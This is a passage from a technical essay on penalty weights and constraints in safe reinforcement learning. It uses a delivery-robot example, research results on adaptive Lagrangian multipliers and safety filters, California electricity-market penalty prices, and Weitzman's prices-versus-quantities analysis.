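The duality gap arises because the robot makes a fresh random choice at each visit. If it could toss a coin once per trip and remember the result, it could take the shortcut on half its trips in both cities. Its worst-case return would then be 11, and the gap would disappear.

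Wang and colleagues respond by restricting λ to a finite range and adding a shrinking correction that steadies its updates. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement, and that the resulting policy complies throughout the uncertainty set. They don't prove that its return is the best possible. They also criticise two earlier methods that estimate worst-case values but then improve the policy with ordinary updates, because changing the policy can also change which environment is worst.

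### The drawbacks of a very large weight

In theory, the weight can be set far above W(E), at a million or a billion for example, because a penalty that is exact at one weight is exact at every higher one. But such a large weight causes difficulties when a computer has to find the optimum.

One problem with a very large weight is numerical. Paulson and colleagues warn that it makes changes in the original objective indiscernible. Computers often store scores as 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. If the weight is a billion and the robot tramples one unit of flowers, its score is close to minus a billion. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 64 apart, so returns of 10 and 12 produce the same score. Compliant policies incur no penalty, so their scores keep full precision, but an untrained robot rarely complies at first.

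Jerez and colleagues, who run their controllers on simple hardware with fixed-point arithmetic, add a quadratic term to their penalty. Their guarantee of numerical stability requires this term, though the penalty can be exact without it.

Heavy penalties also make learning less steady. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.5 and adjusts its share of shortcuts by 0.01 times the slope of its penalised score. Below the budget the slope is 2, so the share rises by 0.02 per update. Above the budget the slope is 2 minus the penalty weight. At a weight of 5, the share falls by 0.03 and stays close to 0.5. At a weight of 100, each overshoot sends the share back to zero, and it takes about 25 updates to recover. The robot then uses about half its budget on average and earns a return of 10.5 instead of 11. Making the updates about 33 times smaller would prevent this but slow learning accordingly.

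*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* points out that an excessive penalty can also stop an agent from exploring. Suppose an inexperienced robot on the safe route strays into a flower bed on one trip in twenty, at a cost of 1, and its budget is zero. At a weight of 5, the route still scores 9.75 on average. At a weight of 1,000, it scores −40. The robot then does better by staying in the depot, which scores 0, but it never gets the practice that would teach it to stop straying.

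Noisy cost estimates have a similar effect, even on an agent that is otherwise optimal. Because the penalty applies only to the excess, overestimates of the cost add to it but underestimates don't offset them, so the agent stays somewhat below its budget. In the two-route example with a budget of 0.5, the robot's best choice at weight w is the cost at which the estimate has a 2/w chance of exceeding the budget. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, it chooses a cost of about 0.47 at a weight of 5 and 0.29 at a weight of 100. Its return falls from 10.95 to 10.59, although both weights are above the threshold and the environment is the same.

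A usable weight has to be above the highest threshold in the range and below the point where training breaks down in any environment. If the thresholds vary widely, there may be no such weight, which is one reason to let the weight adapt to the observed cost.

### A factor of five on six tasks

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* seems to show that a single moderate weight can be enough for several different tasks. Its training method used a penalty factor of 5 on six simulated tasks, including an ant with a speed limit, a quadrotor following a circular path, a robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle, and a car driving through traffic. The researchers found this factor effective on all six.

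The six tasks are more alike than their descriptions suggest. In each, every step either incurs a cost or doesn't, and the agent must keep its predicted future cost below 0.1 in every state it visits. The researchers also didn't rely on the penalty alone. After the trained network proposed an action, a second stage adjusted it in up to 20 small steps to reduce the predicted cost. They added this stage partly because they couldn't establish that a weight of 5 was above the largest multiplier, which they say may be infinite in critically dangerous states.

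The agents also trained from scratch on each task with the factor already set to 5. So the result is evidence that one setting can suit several training runs, but it doesn't show that a weight tuned in one environment still works when an agent re-optimises in another.

Later measurements are consistent with a weight of 5 being high enough for many tasks, but they also suggest that it is too high for some. In Spoor and colleagues' averages for PointGoal and PointPush, the gains per unit of cost are well below 5, although the true thresholds may be higher. But in one environment in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the largest multiplier that preserved three-quarters of the return was 1, so the agent would lose more than a quarter of its return with a multiplier of 5. If the multiplier applies to every unit of cost, as is usual in Lagrangian methods, even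 a perfect optimiser would lose part of that return.

The effect of a penalty weight of 5 depends on the units of reward, so the same weight can suit many tasks only if their designers scaled rewards and costs in similar ways.

### Penalty prices in California's electricity market

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs wholesale electricity markets, has had to choose weights of this kind in public. Its software looks for the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits of the transmission lines. Each constraint has a penalty weight, called a penalty price, in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh). The software relaxes a constraint if enforcing it would cost more than this price. CAISO's "shadow price", the marginal value of relieving a constraint, is the Lagrange multiplier.

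Engineers set these weights, and the system learned none of them. The planning software re-optimises for every trading period, so an inadequate weight affects its plans as soon as conditions change.

In 2016 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered market operators to raise the cap on energy bids from $1,000 to $2,000 per MWh. Suppliers had to justify bids above $1,000 by their costs. CAISO's *Tariff Amendment to Enhance Market Parameters and Import Bidding* (2021) explains why the penalty prices had to change too. The penalty price for failing to meet demand must be at least as high as the highest bid, so that the market uses every available bid before it accepts a shortage. At a penalty price of $1,000, a shortage would look cheaper than power at $1,500. Tavel (2020), in *FERC Order No. 831*, a proposal written for CAISO, likewise notes that the market would not accept bids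 above $1,000 while the penalty price stayed there. (The $1,000 figure applied to the calculation that sets market prices. A separate calculation, which decides who generates, used $6,500.)

The bid cap limits how much the software can save by leaving demand unmet, so it sets a single upper bound on the threshold across the whole range of conditions. That bound doubled when the cap doubled.

CAISO could have used $2,000 at all times, but customers would have paid more because this penalty price, unlike the delivery robot's penalty, can become the market price. Many market participants objected that even a small shortage would raise prices to $2,000, and small shortages often reflect errors in forecasting or modelling. CAISO therefore proposed to keep the old penalty prices in normal conditions and apply the higher ones only if it had verified a bid above $1,000 or if its calculated maximum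 import price was above that level. Even then, a small shortage would not by itself raise the price to $2,000. In effect, CAISO divided the range of conditions in two and set a uniform weight for each part.

A different penalty price proved too low on the interties, the lines that connect California to neighbouring grids. In 2008 CAISO proposed a real-time penalty price of $5,000 for overloading transmission lines within the state. It cut this to $1,500 in 2013, after a year in which relieving congestion became extremely expensive. Its analysis showed that the lower price would relieve about as much congestion at a much lower cost. A year later, the same rule also applied to the interties.

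The $1,500 penalty was enough in ordinary conditions. Suppose energy costs $50 per MWh and the intertie is full. To stay within the limit, the software has to cancel an already scheduled import, at a penalty of up to $1,200, and buy replacement energy for $50. Overloading the line would save at most $1,250 and incur a penalty of $1,500, so the software stays within the limit.

During a shortage there is no replacement energy to buy, so cancelling the import leaves more demand unmet, at a penalty of $1,450 instead of $50. Overloading the line now saves $2,650, which is more than the $1,500 penalty, so the software accepts more imports than the line can carry. The penalty needed to prevent overloading rose because overloading the line now also avoids the penalty for unmet demand.

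CAISO's *Tariff Amendment to Increase Scheduling Parameter Values for Intertie Transmission Constraint Relaxation* (2022) describes two days when this happened at the Malin and Nevada–Oregon Border interties. The problem arose in the day-ahead process on 19 August 2020, when demand was high, and in the real-time market on 9 July 2021, after a wildfire in southern Oregon had forced operators to reduce the limits on both lines. Each time, operators had to cancel the excess imports by hand.

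The table shows how CAISO calculated the new penalty prices (in dollars per MWh) under the lower bid cap. The third row is the sum of the first two and gives the threshold during a shortage.

| | Real-time market | Day-ahead process |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for unmet demand | 1,450 | 1,600 |
| Penalty for cancelling a scheduled import | 1,200 | 1,350 |
| Threshold during a shortage | 2,650 | 2,950 |
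| Previous penalty price | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Allowance for transmission losses | 150 | 150 |
| Additional margin | 100 | 100 |
| Proposed penalty price | 2,900 | 3,200 |

Under the higher bid cap, CAISO proposed to raise the real-time value from $3,000 to $5,800, twice the new value under the lower cap. One passage of its letter gives a day-ahead value of $6,400 under the higher cap, but the summary table and the proposed tariff text keep it at $3,200.

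CAISO simulated the two days again with the new values and found no overscheduling. Those days had revealed the fault, so the simulation is a weak test of other conditions. The calculation in the table is better evidence because it covers any day on which these two constraints conflict and losses stay within the allowance. The calculation was possible only because every relevant gain had a known price, either a bid under the cap or another penalty that CAISO had set. Designers of learned agents seldom know every relevant gain and its size.

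One market participant worried about unintended consequences and suggested reviewing all the penalty prices together. CAISO replied that its analysis found no adverse effects. The concern is reasonable, because if overloading an intertie also relieved a third constraint, that constraint's penalty would add to the gain and could raise the threshold above $2,900.

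## Adjusting the weight in operation, or not relying on it

When the thresholds vary too much for one fixed weight, or nobody knows their range, the operator can adjust the weight in response to observed violations, but it then rises only after violations have occurred. The operator can instead forbid violations with a hard constraint or a filter on the agent's actions. A ban doesn't depend on how much the agent could gain from a violation, but it can fail for other reasons after conditions change.

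### Raising the weight until violations stop

Many safe-learning algorithms already adjust a multiplier λ during training by dual ascent. After each episode, the algorithm compares the observed cost C with the budget b and sets

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − b)),

where η is the step size. The multiplier rises when the agent exceeds its budget and falls when it stays below. The agent maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − b), which charges for every unit of cost.

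Suppose the robot has a budget of zero and a multiplier of 5 when the shortcut's return rises to 18, which raises the threshold to 8. If the multiplier stayed fixed at 5, the robot would trample flowers indefinitely. With a step of 0.4, the multiplier instead rises to 5.4 after the first trip over the flowers, which is still too low to make the robot switch routes. After eight such trips the multiplier is 8.2, the shortcut scores 9.8 against the safe route's 10, and the robot stops taking the shortcut.

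The number of violations follows from the update rule. The multiplier rises by η times the excess, so closing a gap of w* − λ takes a total excess of at least

(w* − λ)/η,

which is 3/0.4 = 7.5 units here, or eight whole trips. A step of 0.04 would allow about 75 violating trips, and a step of 4 only one.

A large step works well in this example because the robot responds at once and never needs a lower multiplier. With a positive budget, a large step can do harm. Suppose the robot can cut a corner by any amount u, which counts u against a budget of 1 and adds ku − u² to its return. It chooses u = (k − λ)/2, so it uses exactly its budget when the multiplier λ is k − 2. If k rises from 7 to 10, the multiplier has to rise from 5 to 8. Substituting the robot's choice into the update rule shows that each episode multiplies the gap between the multiplier and 8 by 1 − η/2, as long as the robot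 still cuts the corner.

| Step size | Multiplier in the first four episodes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5, 5.3, 5.57, 5.81 | approaches 8 slowly, after 15 units of excess in total |
| 2 | 5, 8, 8, 8 | correct after one episode and 1.5 units of excess |
| 3 | 5, 9.5, 7.25, 8.38 | overshoots, then settles |
| 5 | 5, 12.5, 7.5, 8.75 | never settles |

At a multiplier of 12.5, the robot stops cutting the corner and gives up 9 units of return that its budget would have allowed. The economist Martin Weitzman described the same problem for planners who adjust prices in small steps. A footnote to his *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) says that "convergence takes forever" if the step is too small, and that prices never converge if it is too large. The best step in the example is 2 because the cost falls by half a unit for each unit added to the multiplier. Designers seldom know that rate,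 and a shift in conditions can change it.

### Damping the oscillations

A trained agent needs many updates to respond to a new multiplier, and the multiplier keeps rising in the meantime. Stooke and colleagues point out that dual ascent is what engineers call integral control, because the multiplier λ is proportional to the running sum of past excesses over the limit. That sum grows until the cost is back at the limit, and by then the multiplier is often too high. The cost then falls well below the limit, the multiplier drops, and the cycle starts again.

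Their remedy adds two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · D).

Here Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and D is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values are settings. The proportional term, K_P · Δ, raises the multiplier as soon as a violation occurs and disappears once the cost is back at the limit, which damps the swings. The derivative term, K_D · D, responds to a rising cost even while the agent is within its budget.

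In tests on simulated robots, dual ascent alone produced overshoot or oscillation in most environments. In the four studied in detail, adding a proportional term reduced the total violation over a training run for every integral gain K_I below 0.1. A very fast integral term also suppressed violations, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

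These runs measured learning in one environment, not recovery from a shift. Once the cost has settled at the budget after a shift, Δ and D are zero, and the formula gives λ = K_I · I. To hold λ at 8 instead of 5, the sum I has to grow by 3/K_I, whatever the other two settings are. The extra terms therefore can't reduce the net excess, which is the total overshoot of the budget minus the total undershoot. They can only prevent swings in which overshoot and undershoot cancel, and make a larger K_I usable. In the two-route example with K_I = 0.4 and K_P = 2, the robot still makes eight violating trips, but it spreads them over thirteen trips instead of making them in a row.

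Recovery from overshoot can be slow if the requirement is strict. Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, consider a policy that must be safe with a probability of 99.9%. Even a perfectly safe policy exceeds that requirement by only 0.001, so the running sum falls by 0.001 per update, and one unit of overshoot takes 1,000 updates to undo. Their method stops adding to the sum while the violation is large. That helps early in training, when violations are heavy, but after a shift it could keep the multiplier from rising when it is most needed.

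### A multiplier that adapts during deployment

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* introduces A-Lag, which applies dual ascent to a network with frozen parameters. The network learned by imitating a teacher that searches for a hidden task within a cost budget and then exploits what it finds. In deployment it can adapt to a new task because its input includes a record of its earlier episodes.

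A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. A-Lag multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λĉ), where λ is the multiplier, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the network would take the shortcut half the time and predicts a cost of 1 for it and 0 for the other actions, a multiplier of 3 cuts that share to 4.7%. The multiplier starts at zero and changes only after each episode, in proportion to the episode's cost minus the budget. It can't go below zero or above a cap.

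The multiplier therefore sets the weight of predicted cost relative to the network's tendency to choose each action, not directly relative to return. A-Lag has no exactness threshold in the earlier sense, because some probability of a costly action remains at any finite λ.

The researchers tested A-Lag in five environments with tasks that were not used in training. DarkRoom is a grid with a hidden goal and 50 hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot can't sense goals or hazards until it reaches them. In all three, goals and hazards were mostly near the centre in training and near the edge in the tests. HalfCheetah and Ant are running robots with a hidden speed limit, and the test limits were new values from the same range as in training. Each deployment lasted 10 to 50 episodes on one unchanging task, with a randomly chosen budget.

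Each cell of the table gives results, averaged over three training runs, for Safe AD (the same kind of network without A-Lag), A-Lag with its multiplier held at zero, and A-Lag with its multiplier free to adapt. Episodes within the budget count as zero in the average excess. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the return is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal.

| Environment | Cost per episode | Episodes over budget (%) | Average excess | Final return |
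|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 3.85 / 3.64 / 3.45 | 22.9 / 20.9 / 18.0 | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.894 / 0.877 / 0.832 |
| PointGoal | 10.04 / 10.20 / 9.69 | 13.9 / 13.9 / 13.7 | 4.20 / 4.24 / 3.88 | 0.173 / 0.156 / 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 14.77 / 14.28 / 11.80 | 20.7 / 20.1 / 16.4 | 5.84 / 5.72 / 3.99 | 0.489 / 0.506 / 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.70 / 3.89 / 3.59 | 12.3 / 18.2 / 15.8 | 2.46 / 2.20 / 1.99 | 206.7 / 220.9 / 218.5 |
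| Ant | 5.55 / 3.54 / 4.08 | 35.6 / 21.0 / 18.4 | 2.17 / 1.56 / 2.23 | 350.9 / 289.0 / 286.4 |

A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments. Its return was 5% to 7% lower in DarkRoom, PointGoal and CarGoal, 18% lower in Ant, and about 6% higher in HalfCheetah. But the two networks come from separate training runs, so comparing A-Lag with the same network at λ = 0 is a fairer test of the multiplier. In that comparison, the share of episodes over budget fell in every environment, but only by 0.2 to 3.7 percentage points, and 14% to 18% of episodes still exceeded the budget.

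In Ant, the multiplier made violations rarer but larger. Episodes that went over budget did so by about 12 on average, compared with about 7 at λ = 0, and the average cost rose. Ant lost nearly as much return at λ = 0, so the multiplier caused little of that loss.

The researchers prove that a higher multiplier never raises the expected predicted cost if the network's input stays the same. They stress that this doesn't guarantee a lower actual cost, because different actions lead to different situations, or that the agent will meet its budget. Another limitation they name is that the cost prediction covers only the next step and comes only from actions the teacher took. A robot that picks up too much speed on a slope incurs no cost until it reaches the flowers, so the multiplier doesn't discourage the acceleration. The teacher also needs search rules written for each environment. The results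 depend on the training data too. A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in 16 of 25 combinations of environment and data mixture, but in Ant, with data from the weaker teacher only, its cost was 18.95 against 6.15 for Safe AD.

### What adaptation needs

Dual ascent responds only to measured costs. Suppose the robot's camera misses three out of every four trampled flowers, so a trip along the shortcut registers as 0.25 units. The multiplier then has to reach 8/0.25 = 32 instead of 8, and each violating trip raises it by only 0.1. The robot makes about 270 violating trips before it stops, instead of eight. If the camera misses all the damage, as with the newly seeded lawn, the multiplier never changes.

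The violations that occur while the multiplier adjusts also have to be tolerable. Eight trips through a flower bed may be, but not eight collisions with pedestrians. The derivative term can sometimes raise the multiplier before the first violation, but only if the cost rises gradually towards a positive budget, and in the two-route example the cost jumps.

New conditions must also last long enough for the multiplier to adjust. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.5 and alternates between 20 trips in the old city, where the threshold is 2, and 20 in the new one, where it is 8. With a step of 0.4, the multiplier changes by at most 0.2 per trip, or 4 per visit. If it is at 8 when the robot leaves the new city, it falls to 4 in the old one and gets back to 8 only at the end of the next visit to the new one. The robot takes the shortcut on every trip in the new city and on none in the old one.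 Its average cost over both cities is exactly 0.5, so the long-run average would not show that it exceeds the budget in the new city.

With a budget of zero this can't happen, because the robot can't have fewer violations than the budget allows, so the multiplier never falls. It rises until it exceeds the highest threshold the robot has encountered. In effect, dual ascent then finds a uniform weight for the range, but only after the violations that raised the multiplier.

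### Why a cap brings back a fixed threshold

If no policy can comply, the cost stays above the budget and the multiplier grows without limit, so designers often cap it. But a cap below the threshold lets violations continue, because the best policy violates the constraint at every value the multiplier can take. Suppose the cap is 6 and the threshold is 8. After three violating trips, the multiplier reaches 6 and stops. The shortcut then scores 12 and the safe route 10, so the robot tramples flowers on every later trip, as it would under a fixed weight of 6.

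A cap on the multiplier does no harm if it lies above every threshold the agent could meet. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) applies the bound from a cautious policy to a changing environment. The required multiplier never exceeds H/γ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and γ is the slack that some policy has in every episode. A shift that reduces this slack can make an old cap too low.

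A-Lag's caps limit the loss of performance, preserving three-quarters of the return on training tasks, but they don't account for how strong a penalty a new task might need. Peng and colleagues' rule for pausing the running sum can also act as a cap. If the violation after a shift is large enough to trigger the pause, and the proportional term alone can't stop it, the multiplier stays where it is.

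Operators can use the cap as an alarm. If the multiplier stays at its cap while the cost exceeds the budget, the cap is too low, compliance has become impossible, or training has failed. Someone needs to step in in each of these cases.

### Guarantees when conditions keep changing

Theorists have studied how much a learner must lose when rewards, costs and dynamics change from one episode to the next. They measure its total constraint violation and its regret, which is the return it loses compared with a good compliant policy. Under a useful guarantee, both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so their averages per episode approach zero.

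Ding and Lavaei compare the learner with the best compliant policy for each episode. For finitely many states and actions, and with a known γ, they prove that regret and violation both grow at most in proportion to

M^(2/3) · B^(1/3),

leaving out logarithms and factors that don't depend on M or B. M is the number of episodes, and B is the total amount by which the environment and its best policy change. If the robot moves to a new city once, B is fixed, and eight times as many episodes halve the bound on the average violation. If the environment changes by the same amount in every episode, B grows with M, so the bound on the average never shrinks. The method also needs to know B, or an upper bound on it, in advance.

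Their measure of violation lets underspending in one episode cancel overspending in another, as in the example of the alternating cities. They defend this for systems such as energy supply, where supply and demand only have to balance over time. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) allows the same kind of cancellation and proves zero total violation over a long enough run. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* rejects cancellation because avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. It proves a bound of order √T + C, where T is the number of episodes and C, the corruption, is the total distance between the actual environments and the closest unchanging one.

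The two measures of change, C and B, suit different shifts. A day of roadworks in a year adds little to C, but after a permanent move halfway through the year, half of all episodes differ from whichever single environment is used for comparison, so C grows with T and the guarantee is vacuous. B counts a permanent move only once, but frequent changes add up.

Shie Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that no method can keep both regret and constraint violation growing slowly against every sequence of constraints an adversary might choose. Regret here is measured against the best fixed policy that, in hindsight, complies on average. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) still treats this result as a limit on what is possible.

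The robot example shows why. Suppose the budget is an average cost of 0.5 per trip over 200 trips, and on each of the first 100 the shortcut gains 2 in reward at a cost of 1. On the last 100, both routes return the same reward, and either both have zero cost or both have a cost of 1. If the cost is zero, the best fixed policy takes every shortcut, and a robot that held back has lost up to 200 in reward. If the cost is 1, only a robot that took no shortcuts stays within the budget. The robot has to choose before it knows which case it is in, and its loss grows in proportion to the number of trips.

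Methods for this worst case therefore guarantee less return. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) presents a method that keeps violations growing slowly, but it guarantees only a fraction of the best return, on the order of ρ/(ρ + H). Here ρ is the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraints, and H is the number of steps. With ρ = 1 and H = 100, the fraction is about 1%, which is too small to be of much practical use.

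Much stronger guarantees are possible if only the rewards change. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, let an adversary choose the rewards while the costs keep following one unknown distribution. If the learner knows a policy that stays strictly within the constraints, their algorithm complies in every episode with high probability, and its regret still grows slowly. A shortcut that suddenly returns 18 is a change of this kind. A fixed weight of 5 fails to prevent the violation, but an algorithm that learns which policies are safe separately from which are profitable can still prevent it.

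### Starting from a policy that is safe everywhere

Safe meta-learning uses experience of many related tasks to adapt quickly to a new one without violations. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026), an agent first trains in a simulator, where violations do no harm. It learns a set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for almost any task it may meet, and it also learns one cautious policy that satisfies the constraints in all those tasks. On the real task, it starts with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in others.

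A robot with a budget of 0.5 could work this way if it knew a flower-free route in every city. Suppose a promising shortcut has an unknown cost of at most 5. The robot can take it on 10% of trips and stay within budget even in the worst case. If those trips show that the cost is only 1, it can raise the share to 50%.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries on the new task complies, and that the number of trials needed is close to the minimum. They tested the method in a grid world. The proof requires that the new task come from the same distribution as the training tasks and that a single policy comply in all of them by a margin. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a city unlike any in the simulator. An earlier method by Siyuan Xu and Minghui Zhu (2025) is also meant to ensure safety throughout adaptation, but, as Ni and Kamgarpour note, it assumes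 the agent already knows the new task.

Most of this work limits the average cost per episode. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) instead requires safety in every state the agent visits. It adapts the agent's behaviour to what the agent has learned about the task so far, without adjusting the policy's parameters.

### Forbidding violations instead of pricing them

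A planner with a hard constraint searches only among plans that stay within the budget. An action filter similarly restricts any agent, one step at a time. *FAITH* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the filter replaces the agent's proposed action with the closest action a for which B(s, a) ≤ 0, where the function B marks unsafe actions in state s. Neither method compares the gain from a violation with a penalty, so neither has an exactness threshold. A filter that blocks the shortcut when its return is 12 also blocks it when the return is 18 or 1,800.

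*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared a hard override with a Lagrangian penalty on the same safety condition. The agents balanced a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone, and earned more reward for waiting longer between control updates. The override predicted the next state and switched to a simple backup controller if the prediction crossed a limit. Agents with the override had no hard violations. With the penalty, even the best saved version violated the condition up to 35% of the time on the drone, and its intervals between updates were 21% to 52% shorter than with the override across the three systems. On a more complex drone, neither kind of agent had any violations. The penalised agents trained and ran in the same conditions, so their failures reflect the difficulty of training with a changing multiplier, not a change in conditions.

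The researchers tested shifts with the override in place by changing each system's mass by up to 30% without retraining. Every run stayed stable. When the cart-pole was 30% lighter, the override took control on 14% of steps and the average interval between updates fell by 37%. The limit held, but the shift reduced the agent's reward.

### How filters fail after a shift

A filter depends on a model of what each action will do. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested one that had learned from data with a friction coefficient of 1.0. At 0.7, the vehicle's planner alone was unsafe on 7 of 16 obstacle layouts, and with the filter on 1 of 16. The filter helped a great deal, but on lower friction it also had to relax its constraint several times as often, on about 1% of steps compared with 0.16%. (The diabetes study's filter depended on its glucose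 forecasts in the same way.)

A filter that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them also depends on a penalty weight. Suppose a filter has a speed limit of 3 and minimises the squared change to the proposed speed plus a penalty of w for each unit above the limit. If the agent proposes a speed of 5, w must be at least 4 to hold the limit. If it proposes 10, w must be at least 14. An agent that has become greedier or more capable may propose actions so extreme that the filter's weight is too low to hold the limit.

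Optimisation can also lead a policy to states where a safety filter is wrong. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that safety margins set from recorded data fail once a policy trains through the filter, because the policy learns to visit states that were rare in the recordings, where the filter's model may be wrong. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that the same kind of mismatch makes safety estimates inaccurate in filters that work from camera images. The improved filter it proposes still has no formal guarantee, and it may push a robot into unfamiliar states where the original policy can't finish the task.

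Delay causes trouble for filters as well as penalties. According to *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026), conventional filters of this type check only whether the agent is safe now, not whether it can still recover later. The paper's filter also requires a feasible way back to safety. An agent trained with it succeeded in 61.4% of runs in a strongly shifted environment, so the extra check didn't solve the whole problem.

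A filter fails as easily as a penalty when the definition of harm is incomplete. If B covers flower beds but not newly seeded lawns, the robot may drive over the lawn. The filter can even make this more likely, because it picks the permitted action closest to the forbidden one, and the lawn may be right beside the flower bed.

Finally, there may be no permitted action. If the robot is rolling down a slope and can't avoid the flowers, the definition in *FAITH* doesn't identify the least harmful choice. A penalty still ranks the options, since trampling one flower scores better than trampling ten. A hard constraint therefore needs a separate rule for emergencies, such as minimising the violation first and using return only to choose among the options that tie.

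### When a wrong price is worse than a wrong limit

Weitzman asked whether a planner should control an activity by setting a price for it or by fixing its quantity. With complete knowledge the two are equivalent, because each quantity has a price that leads to it. He notes that this can fail without convexity. It fails, for example, for a robot that must commit to one of two routes. Under uncertainty, the planner has to set the price or quantity before knowing the conditions, and neither will be exactly right afterwards.

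Applied to the robot, a fixed price lets the amount of damage vary when the gain from violating changes. A fixed limit holds the damage constant and lets the sacrificed return vary. To compare the two errors, suppose that cutting a corner by u brings a marginal gain of k − au and does a marginal harm of h + mu. The designers choose either a limit on u or a price per unit that leads to the best amount for the k they expect. If k turns out to be higher by θ, then

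- the best amount rises by θ/(a + m);
- under the limit, the amount doesn't change, so it is too low by θ/(a + m);
- under the price, it rises by θ/a, so it is too high by θm/(a(a + m)).

The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so the price loses (m/a)² times as much as the limit. If θ averages zero and has variance σ², the expected advantage of the price is

σ²(a − m)/(2a²).

A penalty weight is better than a limit if marginal harm rises more slowly than marginal gain falls, and a limit is better if marginal harm rises faster. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) states the same criterion for pollution and finds that it also holds for jurisdictions that affect one another.

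In the table, a is 2 and the designers expect k to be 10, so they choose either a limit of 1 or a penalty weight of 8. Then k rises to 16, and the robot cuts 1 unit under the limit and 4 under the penalty.

| Marginal harm | Best amount | Loss under the limit | Loss under the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises slowly: 7.5 + 0.5u | 3.4 | 7.2 | 0.45 |
| Rises steeply: 8u | 1.6 | 1.8 | 28.8 |

Weitzman's example of when to set a quantity rather than a price is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would leave the number uncertain, and too few would be disastrous. Limits suit collisions and irreversible damage for the same reason. A penalty is better when each unit of harm is about as bad as the last and obeying a limit might mean sacrificing a lot. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine and the safe route closes, a strict ban on touching flowers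 could do far more harm than trampling them.

An exact penalty combines the two. While w exceeds the threshold, the agent treats the budget as a limit. Once the threshold rises above w, the agent weighs the penalty against the gain from exceeding the budget. As in the fenced flower bed example, this change is welcome only if w reflects the real harm per unit. Otherwise, the agent makes trade-offs that nobody meant to allow.

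Weitzman adds that the choice wouldn't matter if planners could revise their instructions continuously and producers responded at once. Dual ascent moves in that direction, but it raises the weight only after violations, which makes it unsuitable for the most serious harms. A designer can use different methods for different harms. The delivery robot could have an adjustable penalty for trampling flowers and a hard limit on its speed near pedestrians that applies however late the parcel is.
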